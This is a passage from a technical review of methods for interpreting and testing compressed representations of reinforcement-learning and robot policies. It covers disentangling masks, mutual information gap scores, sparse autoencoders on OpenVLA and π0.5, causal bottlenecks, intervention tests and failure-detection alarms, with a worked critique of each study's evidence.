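In both variants, Lu and colleagues train the factors together with the policy, updating the encoder, the masks and the Q-functions in turn while the agent plays. The results therefore don't show how well masks could be fitted to a finished policy. Only the Q-Mask policy uses the factors to choose its actions. In R-Mask, the masks show what predicts the reward, but the Q-functions could respond to a passing bird that no mask covers.

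### What the masks achieved

Fidelity here is the share of decisions in which the masked input and the full input give the same best action. Sparsity is the average fraction of the state that the masks keep. Lu and colleagues also trained "Lite" versions without the sparsity and orthogonality losses.

| Game | Variant | Fidelity | Fraction kept | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | R-Mask | 84.6% | 0.106 | 14.5 |
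| Gopher | R-Mask Lite | 79.9% | 0.488 | 12.5 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask | – | 0.782 | 13.6 |
| Gopher | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.468 | 12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask | 65.8% | 0.435 | 27.9 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | R-Mask Lite | 88.2% | 0.932 | 29.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask | – | 0.0003 | 19.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Q-Mask Lite | – | 0.826 | 29.9 |

The separation losses succeeded only with R-Mask on Gopher, where they reduced the kept fraction from about half to a tenth and fidelity rose. On Ms. Pac-Man, the same losses lowered R-Mask's fidelity by 22 points. With Q-Mask, they produced denser masks on Gopher, but on Ms. Pac-Man they removed nearly everything and reduced the agent's return by a third. Low fidelity is hard to interpret for R-Mask because its Q-functions learned from full states and may choose poor actions on masked states simply because those states are unfamiliar.

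The orthogonality scores don't show whether the factors are separate. They range from −8.4 to 41, but the paper's formula can't produce a negative number. The formula adds the sizes of two masks, subtracts their overlap and divides by the size of the state. This gives the share of the state that the two masks cover together, although the paper presents it as their overlap. Higher scores are better according to the caption of the results table, but lower scores are better according to the text.

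Lu and colleagues tested the factors in a 4 × 4 grid with a treasure worth 2 and a monster worth −2, where the ideal factors are known. The state consists of six coordinates, two each for the agent, the treasure and the monster. The ideal treasure factor keeps the coordinates of the agent and the treasure, and the ideal monster factor keeps those of the agent and the monster. Q-Mask had an average score of 0.51 and R-Mask 1.91, where a score below 1 counts as good. The R-Mask treasure factor still contained the monster's coordinates.

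R-Mask can predict the total reward accurately but divide it incorrectly between the factors. When the agent can step right onto the treasure, R-Mask predicts that this move will earn 2.288 from the treasure factor and −0.290 from the monster factor. The sum, 1.998, is almost exactly right, but the parts should be 2 and 0. Moving down earns nothing, but the predicted parts are 0.280 and −0.262. The loss depends only on the total, so it doesn't penalize errors in the two parts that cancel out.

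The ideal factors in this grid overlap because both need the agent's position, so an orthogonality loss at full strength would penalize them. Lu and colleagues accept that some overlap is inevitable. In Ms. Pac-Man, the masks for ghosts and energy pills were often similar, probably because ghosts become edible only after the player eats a pill.

Some of the explanation comes from the separate Q-functions rather than the masks. In one Gopher scene, the agent moves left instead of moving left and hitting. Moving left alone has a higher expected reward from gophers (0.882 versus 0.486) and a slightly lower one from holes (0.683 versus 0.730), so the gopher reward decides the choice. The masks show the farmer and the gopher, from which Lu and colleagues infer that the agent is positioning itself to earn a double reward. They acknowledge that such interpretations are subjective and leave a user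 study for future work.

### The mutual information gap

Scoring how well a code separates the factors requires a list of the true factors. Researchers have such a list for test images of coloured shapes that they draw, because they chose each colour and position. For this setting, Chen, Li, Grosse and Duvenaud proposed the mutual information gap in 2018. For each factor, it measures how much information each unit has about the factor, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and divides by the factor's entropy. The result is 1 if one unit determines the factor completely and the others have no information about it.

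In the taxi example with four equally common combinations, the clean code has a gap of 1 for both facts. The mixed code has a gap of 1 for the passenger and 0 for the fuel, because neither unit alone carries any information about the fuel. Its average gap is 0.5, so the gap detects a mixture that total correlation misses.

Nobody has such a list of factors for a trained policy. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) build a substitute from decision trees in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. They record a robot policy's neurons as it acts, and for each neuron they train a tree to predict its activity from the state of the world. Each route from a tree's root to a leaf is a decision path, such as "leaning left and turning clockwise", and counts as a factor that is either true or false at a given moment.

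These factors overlap. If one path means "moving forward fast" and another "moving forward slowly", a neuron that follows one of them also carries information about the other. The adapted gap allows for this:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\mathrm{Ent}(P_k)}\Big(I(Z_{i^*};P_k) - \max_{j\neq i^*} I(Z_j;P_k\,|\,P_{k(j)})\Big).$$

Here P_k is one of K paths, Z_{i*} is the neuron with the most information about P_k, and P_{k(j)} is the path that neuron j has the most information about. The conditional information is the information neuron j carries about P_k beyond what P_{k(j)} already provides. Because this is hard to estimate, Wang and colleagues use a lower bound, I(Z_j;P_k) − I(P_k;P_{k(j)}), or zero if this is negative. The formula subtracts this term, so using the lower bound can raise the gap but not lower it.

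The substitute factors also come from the neurons under test. In the mixed taxi code, the passenger unit's tree has two paths, and the other unit's tree has four, one per combination. The two units are equally informative about each of those four paths, so the average gap is 0.33 without the correction. With the correction it can reach 0.59, because the correction attributes the passenger unit's information to overlap between paths. The measure still ranks the mixed code below the clean one, but by a smaller margin.

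Wang and colleagues compared six small network designs on a pendulum, a simulated running robot (HalfCheetah) and a driving simulator. ODE-RNN, CfC and the neural circuit policy (NCP) have memories that evolve in continuous time, and NCP also has sparse wiring. The number of paths per neuron measures how much a person has to read.

| Network | Gap, HalfCheetah | Paths per neuron | Gap, driving | Paths per neuron |
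|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.182 | 5.66 | 0.135 | 4.88 |
| GRU | 0.183 | 5.78 | 0.161 | 3.88 |
| LSTM | 0.145 | 5.62 | 0.195 | 4.25 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.188 | 6.00 | 0.159 | 5.25 |
| CfC | 0.160 | 5.94 | 0.139 | 5.50 |
| NCP | 0.216 | 3.94 | 0.390 | 4.12 |

Networks with a larger gap tended to have shorter explanations. The rank correlation with three measures of explanation size was between 0.42 and 0.50 for HalfCheetah and between 0.66 and 0.77 for driving. An earlier study found that people take longer over larger explanations, which is why Wang and colleagues treat size as a stand-in for readability. They didn't test readers. The explanation sizes also come from the same trees as the factors, so some agreement is likely in any case.

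One HalfCheetah neuron rose and fell with the phases of the gait, and another peaked when the robot was about to trip. But Wang and colleagues also tried to infer the path through a neuron's decision tree from the neuron's value alone, as an engineer would have to if the true state were hidden. Only 48% to 59% of the rules on the inferred path were true for HalfCheetah, and 24% to 47% for the pendulum. The trees describe when a neuron tends to be active much better than they identify the state at a given moment.

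### Sparse autoencoders

Most of the codes so far are narrower than the internal state. A sparse autoencoder goes the other way. Its code has many more units than the layer it reads, but only a few of them are non-zero for any given state. In the usual version, the encoder multiplies the internal state h by a matrix, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The decoder reconstructs h as a sum of fixed directions, one per unit, each scaled by the unit's value. Training minimises

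$$\|\hat h - h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|,$$

where ĥ is the reconstruction.

A wider code can be easier to read because a layer can store more features than it has numbers, provided few occur together. For example, a layer with two numbers can store three features as directions 120 degrees apart. Neither number corresponds to a single feature, but a wider code can have one unit for each feature, computed by measuring the activation along that feature's direction and setting negative values to zero. If only the first feature is present, the measurements are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the code is 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right. If two features are present, their units are 0.5 each. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the information is lost.

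A sparse autoencoder's penalty limits activity rather than information. It therefore leaves a reader only a few active units to inspect at a time, but the code is not short, as the earlier count of description length showed. Like other sparsity penalties, it can also favour a single unit for "passenger and low fuel" over separate units for each condition.

Nothing in the loss refers to the policy's decisions either.

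### An agent that guesses a hidden rule

In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026), Tan, Zhao and colleagues add a term for the decisions. Their agent plays the Game of Hidden Rules. It sees a board of nine objects and moves them one at a time into four buckets. The game accepts or rejects each move according to one of two shape-based rules, which the agent never sees.

| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
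|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The rules disagree about every shape, so a single move reveals which one applies. The best strategy is to guess a rule and switch if the move is rejected. This strategy averages half a mistake per game, or about 5.6% of the nine moves that clear the board.

The policy is a six-layer transformer with 256 activations per layer. Its input includes up to eight earlier rounds of moves and feedback. Tan and colleagues trained it first on scripted successful moves and then by trial and error, and froze it before the analysis. It behaves as expected in the example games. Under rule 1, it tries a triangle in bucket 2, and when that move is rejected, it puts the next triangle in bucket 3.

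They then fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations from which the policy chooses its moves. One of its units has the number 8720, so the code is more than 30 times as wide as the layer. The loss is

$$\|\hat h - h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j| + \alpha\,\|G(z) - \ell\|^2,$$

where ℓ holds the policy's logits, the scores that it converts into action probabilities. G is a linear map that predicts them from the code, and α is 0.1.

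The added term should protect a feature that is small in the activations but matters for the move, because dropping that feature now raises two errors. Tan and colleagues don't report results for an autoencoder trained without the term, so what effect it had is unknown.

Squared error on logits is also a crude proxy for the divergence between action distributions. Suppose the policy has two actions. If the true logits are 5 and 0, predicting 7 and 0 gives a squared error of 4 but a divergence of only 0.011 bits, because the policy was already nearly certain to choose the first action. If the true logits are 0 and 0, predicting 1 and 0 gives a squared error of 1 and a divergence of 0.173 bits. The term therefore penalises the first error four times as heavily as the second, even though the second changes the policy's behaviour much more.

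To score the features, Tan and colleagues treated each shape and each bucket as a concept. For each concept, they selected the units that, when active, coincided with it at least 80% of the time. Recall is the share of decisions with the concept in which at least one selected unit was active. Group precision is how often the concept was present when any selected unit was active.

| Concepts | Recall | Group precision |
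|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect recall for buckets is not strong evidence that individual units represent them. When some unit in a bucket's group was active, the policy chose that bucket only about half the time. Each selected unit is mostly right, but the units make errors in different places, so the errors add up across the group. In a code with thousands of units, many narrow units can together cover a concept even if none of them represents it. The added loss also trains the code to predict the policy's output, which includes the bucket.

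Tan and colleagues describe two single units, each of which responds to a combination of conditions. One is active when the agent starts a game by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time. The other is active when the agent correctly puts a square in bucket 2. An explanation of the agent's strategy would ideally include a factor for the rule it currently believes. No reported unit represents that rule across all four shapes, and the researchers scored units only against shapes and buckets.

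### Concepts shared by a team

*Escaping Local Views* builds concepts into a team of agents so that every decision passes through them. Each agent computes its concepts from its recurrent memory. A concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and the agent blends them according to the estimated probability that the concept is present. The value of each action is a weighted sum of the concepts, with weights that depend on a latent variable computed from the whole team's concepts.

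The method's sufficiency guarantee is a lower bound on the concepts' information about the global state of the game, not about the action. Information about the health of an enemy at the far end of the map counts towards that bound even if no agent's choice depends on it. Another loss trains the concepts to reconstruct each agent's own observation, which also rewards detail whether or not it is useful for choosing an action.

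The loss includes a compression penalty on the step from the concepts to the latent variable, but nothing limits how much information passes from an agent's memory into its concepts. No term penalises total correlation or shared information between concepts.

The claim that the concepts are separate rests on two figures. The first is a two-dimensional map in which the vectors of different concepts form distinct clusters. But each concept has its own output network, so two concepts that both recorded an agent's health could still form two clusters. The second shows how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, and a matching then assigns each part to a different concept. The matching would give each part its own concept even if the influences were spread across many concepts, and it describes the reconstruction rather than the choice of action.

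Keeping explanations short can also hurt performance. In StarCraft battles, agents with 8 concepts did much worse on a hard map than agents with 16 or 24, and having 24 helped in the larger battles.

### Beliefs in separate subspaces

Training can separate factors without any penalty when separation makes prediction easier. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) shows this for transformers that predict the next token in an exchange between simulated agents. These transformers are not policies trained for reward. The agents are small random machines whose hidden states the experimenters know.

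An ideal predictor keeps a belief state. Suppose it believes with probability 0.9 that a taxi has a passenger and with probability 0.2 that its fuel is low. If the two are independent, it can calculate the probabilities of all four combinations (0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02) by multiplication, so it only needs to store two numbers. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that beliefs about two interacting agents keep this product form at every step if they start independent and the observer sees everything the agents send each other. Because the observer has seen each message, it can update its belief about each agent separately.

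Keeping a separate belief for each agent takes fewer numbers because the dimensions add instead of multiplying. Suppose one agent has m hidden states, and the other has n hidden states and k possible actions waiting to be sent. A belief over all combinations needs mnk − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs need (m − 1) + (nk − 1). If m, n and k are all 3, separate beliefs need 10 numbers instead of 26. For N agents that pass messages around a circle, each with 3 states and 3 actions, separate beliefs need 8N numbers instead of 9^N − 1. With five agents, that is 40 instead of 59,048.

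The trained transformers represented the agents' beliefs separately rather than as an exact joint belief. For a pair of agents, a linear probe on the last layer recovered each agent's belief with an R² of at least 0.992. With three or more agents in the circle, the number of directions that explained 95% of the variation in the activations was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs. The exact joint belief would have needed 19, 52 and 124 directions for three, four and five agents, 2.5 to 11 times as many.

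A probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network used it, Ehrlich and colleagues ran the transformer on a different sequence, took its belief about one agent and wrote that into the matching subspace of the original run. They then compared the next prediction with the correct one for the combined beliefs. The patch reduced the KL divergence between the two by about 98% relative to an edit with no effect. Blending the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its output from the belief. This kind of steering was less effective for some of the simulated processes.

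The separation weakened when the experimenters hid one agent's messages, which they call coarse-graining. In the test process, an observer who sees every message needs 8 dimensions for its beliefs, and one who misses half the conversation needs about 22. The transformers also needed more directions when messages were hidden, averaging 27 instead of 16, and the number was higher with hidden messages in all ten paired comparisons.

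In the taxi example, suppose an observer has no idea whether there is a passenger or whether fuel is low, and then learns only that both are true or neither is. The belief about each fact stays at 50%, but "passenger only" and "low fuel only" are now impossible. Two separate beliefs can't rule out those combinations, so they would leave 2 bits of uncertainty when the observer has only 1.

Many policies, like that observer, see only part of their surroundings. If such a policy tracks how two facts are correlated, a penalty that forces the factors to be independent removes information it uses. A policy trained on reward may also keep only the parts of a belief that affect its actions, like the T-maze agent that forgets its place in the corridor. Ehrlich and colleagues trained their probes on the exact beliefs, which an engineer with a trained robot doesn't have.

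## Testing whether the compressed state is faithful

A probe can recover a belief from a network that never uses it, so Ehrlich and colleagues also overwrote the belief and measured how the predictions changed. Tests of a compressed policy similarly vary in strength. The weakest compares decisions on recorded situations, a stronger one lets the code control the agent, and the strongest changes one factor and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

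### Agreement on recorded situations

An open-loop test compares the policy's decisions with those made from the compressed state in the same recorded situations, using either the share of matching actions or the average KL divergence. It takes little compute because it doesn't require running the agent again.

The share of matching actions needs a baseline, because a repetitive policy is easy to match. The T-maze agent moves forward in nine decisions out of ten, so a compressed state with a single codeword matches 90% of its actions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled deep policies into decision trees and regression models. One of its Ms. Pac-Man policies took the same action throughout the recordings, so a constant action would match it perfectly.

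Small errors add up over an episode. If the code disagrees with the policy in 1% of steps, independently across steps, the chance of no disagreement in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% requires a disagreement rate of about one step in 2,000. Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of data. Even a test with no disagreements in 1,000 independent decisions is compatible with a rate of 0.3%, at which about a quarter of 100-step episodes would contain a disagreement.

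If the code acts in place of the policy, the KL divergence between their probabilities for whole episodes is exactly the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the policy's own episodes. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as a crash, then differs by at most √(D/2), where D is that sum in nats. To guarantee a difference below 0.1 over 100 steps, the divergence must average less than about 0.0003 bits per step. The pairwise merge of the four-state policy loses 0.052 bits per step, about 180 times that limit. The inequality covers the worst case, so the real difference may be much smaller.

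Averages also hide rare decisions that matter. Suppose a taxi makes 1,000 decisions a day, and one of them is whether to stop at a level crossing when a train is coming. A code that always gets this decision wrong still agrees with the policy 99.9% of the time. The situation may not even be in the recordings, since one that occurs once in 10,000 decisions has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. The converted Breakout policy of Koul and colleagues failed to press the fire button because the situation that required it was so rare. Weighting each disagreement by the value it loses makes such errors visible, but only for recorded situations, so engineers also need to stage the situations they fear.

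Fidelity can also fail once the code is used to choose actions. Qian and colleagues fitted their surrogates to every situation the policy met in 1,000 episodes per environment, which makes a surrogate accurate where the policy goes. But the surrogate's first mistake can lead to a situation the policy would never have reached, for which the surrogate has no examples. With 1% disagreement, on average more than a third of the steps in a 100-step episode come at or after the first disagreement. Dataset aggregation, a standard remedy, lets the surrogate act, records what the policy would have done in the situations it reaches, and refits the surrogate on the enlarged data.

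### Letting the code act

A closed-loop test replaces the internal state with its reconstruction from the code and lets the agent run. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee et al., 2026) applies this test to two robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens, each chosen from 256 possible values. π0.5 processes images and text with a backbone and produces continuous movements with a separate network, the action expert.

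A sparse autoencoder with about 64 active units was fitted to one layer at a time. The policies were then run on the simulated LIBERO tasks with that layer's activations replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Success, original | Success, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
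| OpenVLA, layer 24 | 99.8% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

At layer 16 of OpenVLA, losing 0.1% of the variance was enough to make the policy fail. Jin and colleagues explain that a small error can change which of the 256 values the policy picks, and that these changes compound over an episode. In failed runs, the policy typically collapsed to near-zero movements. The camera image then stayed the same, so the policy kept repeating them. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better.

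A code can pass this test and still give a false explanation. When Danesh and colleagues pruned their Pong machine, it kept its score but used the screen less. The test is also uninformative if the policy doesn't use the activations that the code replaces. π0.5 discards the output of its last backbone layer, so any code inserted there would pass, even one that is always zero. Jin and colleagues left that layer out.

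### The causal information bottleneck

A code can predict a policy's actions accurately from a part of the internal state that the policy doesn't use. In the earlier taxi example, the policy uses the "passenger aboard" component, but the bottleneck objective scored "meter running" just as highly because the two agreed in every recorded trip.

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replaced the prediction term with a measure of control. For a policy, their objective is to minimise

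$$I(H;Z) - \beta\, I_c(A \mid do(Z)),$$

$$I_c(A \mid do(Z)) = \mathrm{Ent}(A) - \sum_z p^*(z)\,\mathrm{Ent}(A \mid do(z)).$$

The notation do(z) means that someone sets the code to z instead of observing it there. Because the code is only a summary, setting it means choosing one of the internal states that z stands for and putting the policy into that state:

$$p(a \mid do(z)) = \sum_h p^*(h|z)\, p(a \mid do(h)), \qquad p^*(h|z) = \frac{p(z|h)}{\sum_{h'} p(z|h')}.$$

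These weights give every internal state the same chance of being chosen, however often it occurs in the recordings, and p*(z) is the frequency of codeword z when states are chosen this way. Simoes and colleagues allow other weights but use equal ones in practice.

Suppose half the taxi's trips have a passenger, and the policy drives to the station exactly when there is one. The passenger component and the meter component are each a 1-bit code that predicts the action perfectly, so the ordinary objective is 1 − β for both. Now suppose all four combinations of passenger and meter are equally likely. Setting the passenger component determines the action regardless of the meter component, so the passenger code has 1 bit of control and an objective of 1 − β. Setting the meter component leaves the passenger component on half the time, so the action stays 1 bit uncertain, the control is zero, and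 the objective is 1. Minimizing the causal objective therefore selects the passenger code at every β above zero.

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three invented systems. They gave the algorithm only observational data and specified which variable to adjust for, so it calculated the effects of interventions without performing any.

- In the first system, the outcome depends on whether a number is odd or even. Nothing else influences both the number and the outcome, so the ordinary and causal objectives coincide. The causal method found the right grouping in every run.
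- In the second, two binary inputs affect the outcome only through their sum, while a third variable influences both the first input and the outcome. The causal method recovered the sum in 98% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck gave the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) different codewords, although setting either pair has the same effect. Observing (0,1) also reveals the value of the third variable, which helps prediction.
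- In the third, three of four mutations affect the body mass of mice, and the strain of mouse influences both the mass and two of the mutations. One mutation protects the mouse only when two others are both present. The causal method found this in 95% of runs. The ordinary bottleneck missed the protective effect and used the fourth mutation, which has no effect at all.

These systems have at most 16 input combinations, and none is a neural policy. The ordinary bottleneck's three-update loop doesn't apply here, so Simoes and colleagues used gradient descent from several starting points. They leave continuous variables to future work.

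Policies are easier in one respect, because an engineer can set their activations directly instead of inferring the effect. If H is everything the policy uses to compute its action, the action probabilities are the same whether a state is observed or set. The two objectives then differ only in how they weight the states, including combinations that never occurred, and that difference exposes the meter code. If the code instead reads only some units, the rest of the network can influence both those units and the action, as the mouse strain did. Weighting states equally also has a drawback, because some combinations of activations may be impossible for any real input to produce, and the policy's response to them may explain nothing about its normal behaviour.

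### From heat maps to interventions

The same problem arises with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen argued that people often use these maps to explain an agent's strategy in ways that no evidence could contradict. They treated such explanations as hypotheses, changed the game, and checked whether the maps and the agent's behaviour changed as the hypotheses predicted. In Breakout, for example, people had taken bright patches around a tunnel through the bricks as evidence that the agent aims for tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel, the patches did not reliably move with it. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them.

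The same criticism applies to a code whose factors have names. The label "closing the gripper", given to a factor because it is active when the gripper closes, is a hypothesis. An intervention can refute it if the researcher predicts the effect in advance and, as a control, makes a change of the same size elsewhere.

### Changing one feature in a robot policy

Jin and colleagues chose which features to test by matching them to events in the robot's behaviour. They found the turning points in the gripper's path and grouped them by appearance, robot position and time, which gave events such as approaching, grasping and releasing. They then scored each feature by how sharply its activity spiked or switched at those events. Because the events came from the robot's movements alone, the features could not influence which moments were chosen.

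Each test zeroed one feature and added only the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activations. This avoids the reconstruction error that had already halved OpenVLA's success. Success rates were averaged over the top five features for OpenVLA and the top three for π0.5.

| Policy and layer | No change | Features tied to events | Features most active overall | Random features |
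|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, features chosen because they matched events mattered more than features that were merely active. In the action expert, zeroing almost any strongly active feature stopped the robot from working, so zeroing one there can't show that it represents a particular event.

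Further controls weaken the case that individual features have specific meanings. Jin and colleagues took the best feature for an event in one task and suppressed it both in that task and in a different one. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other, and π0.5's fell by 24.0 and 26.9. The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share. In another control, they weakened a selected feature in the action expert by 40%, and success fell from 99.0% to 77.0%. Success fell to 79.5% after a change of the same size along a principal component, a direction in which the activations vary a lot, and to 89.0% after one along a random direction. Much of the damage therefore came simply from disturbing the network. The same test on OpenVLA had no measurable effect in any direction.

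A lasting change can also push the robot into situations it would not normally meet. On tasks that π0.5 otherwise completed, zeroing a feature for the whole episode reduced the success rate to 16.7%, while zeroing it for only the last 30 steps reduced it to 71.1%. Zeroing a random feature for the same 30 steps reduced it to 91.7%. Zeroing can also change the robot's behavior without making it fail. In OpenVLA runs that succeeded both with and without zeroing, zeroing event features moved the gripper's path by 4.47 cm on average, compared with 1.84 cm for random features.

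### Named features and robot failures

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept only if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature fired, both in the episodes used for naming and in new ones. For OpenVLA, the new episodes included an unseen task. Individual neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of the network produced no names that met the 90% threshold. For the two policies with an action expert, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, single activations also produced some movement names that did.

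They then clamped named features to a high value while the robot ran in simulation. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps that moved in the named direction from at most 0.25 to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 motion concepts. Clamping other features to the same multiple of their maximum, or pushing along random directions, barely moved the arm.

In π0.5, the clamp moved the arm along the right axis but in the wrong direction. The feature named for movement towards +x lowered the share of steps in that direction from 0.36 to 0.06, while random features gave 0.48. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions and say the name still identifies the quantity the policy acts through. But an engineer who read the name as "this feature makes the arm move towards +x" would have been wrong, and no measure of how well the feature predicts movement would have revealed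 the mistake.

An alarm for failing episodes uses the same features. AUROC measures the chance that a failure gets a higher alarm score than a success, and 0.5 is random guessing. On π0.5 in simulation, the alarm reached 0.991 with named features and 0.988 with the full activations, with false alarms in 3% and 6% of successful episodes, respectively. On a physical robot, the main version scored 0.70 and 0.60 on two tasks, and the uncertainty ranges included 0.5. Operators stopped a failing robot within about two seconds, so there was little of each failure to detect.

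Explaining the failures was harder. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the record of named features. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of its answers matched that record. But it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues blame the limited list of concepts. They did not clamp features on the physical robot.

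### Whether sparse codes keep the outcome

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether a sparse code loses information about success. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on ten long LIBERO tasks, of which 51.6% of runs succeeded, and trained simple classifiers to predict the outcome of an unfinished episode. On 95 held-out episodes, the AUROC was 0.81 from the sparse code and 0.80 from the full activations. The code can't contain more information than the activations it comes from, so its slightly higher AUROC reflects either chance or the code being easier for the classifier to use.

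They also measured whether the warning came in time. To estimate when a failing robot could no longer recover, they ran four continuations from saved simulator states with randomly sampled actions. Before that point, the AUROC was 0.71 for the sparse code and 0.65 for the full activations, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful episodes. A strict alarm caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successful episodes.

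Some of the classifier's skill may come from recognising the task. Success ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, and a predictor given only each task's success rate would have an AUROC of about 0.70 on these episodes. Rogers and colleagues compare their classifier with one that always predicts the more common outcome, which doesn't rule out this explanation. They ran no interventions and describe the features as markers of the outcome, not causes. They also trained the autoencoder on all 500 episodes, including the held-out ones, though without using the outcomes.

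Jin and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenVLA that controlled for the task, and their sparse codes did lose information. The figures are balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5.

| LIBERO tasks | Sparse code | Full activations | Task identity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.794 | 0.976 | 0.550 |
| Object | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.636 |
| Goal | 0.837 | 0.896 | 0.627 |
| Long tasks | 0.791 | 0.893 | 0.538 |

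The two studies can both be right. Jin and colleagues averaged the activations over the whole episode, including the end, when the outcome is often obvious. Rogers and colleagues predicted from the episode so far, and their full activations were less informative, so there was less information for the code to lose.

### How far to trust the scores

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders on language models. It recomputed each score with different random seeds, tracked it during training, and, where possible, checked it on artificial data whose true features are known.

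Two of the six evaluations failed. Both remove the features most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on classifiers trained to detect concepts. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with true quality at its usual setting, and at larger settings its score fell as the autoencoder trained. Spurious correlation removal gave a perfect autoencoder a lower score than 11 of 35 trained ones. The most reliable evaluation, which trains classifiers on a few features across 113 datasets, varied by only 0.2% between seeds but still distinguished poorly between variants of the same design. Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure, but OpenVLA's collapse shows that it can be a poor measure of behaviour.

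The audit covers only language models, so applying it to robot policies is an inference. It suggests giving little weight to small gaps, such as 0.81 against 0.80, when they come from a single autoencoder, and repeating the removal tests with different numbers of features, because that number affected how the two failed scores ranked autoencoders. Chanin also cites work by Korznikov and colleagues in which random features matched trained ones on several standard tests, so controls like the untrained network of Ahmed and colleagues are essential.

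Retraining the autoencoder is another useful check. Ahmed and colleagues fitted two autoencoders to OpenVLA from different random starts, and the two shared 81% to 83% of their named features. Jin and colleagues trained three per site and found that any two shared at most two of their top five event features. In the action expert, zeroing each autoencoder's top features still lowered success by 67 to 89 points, so the damage was repeatable despite the differences in features. An explanation that depends on a particular feature needs evidence that a second autoencoder also finds it.
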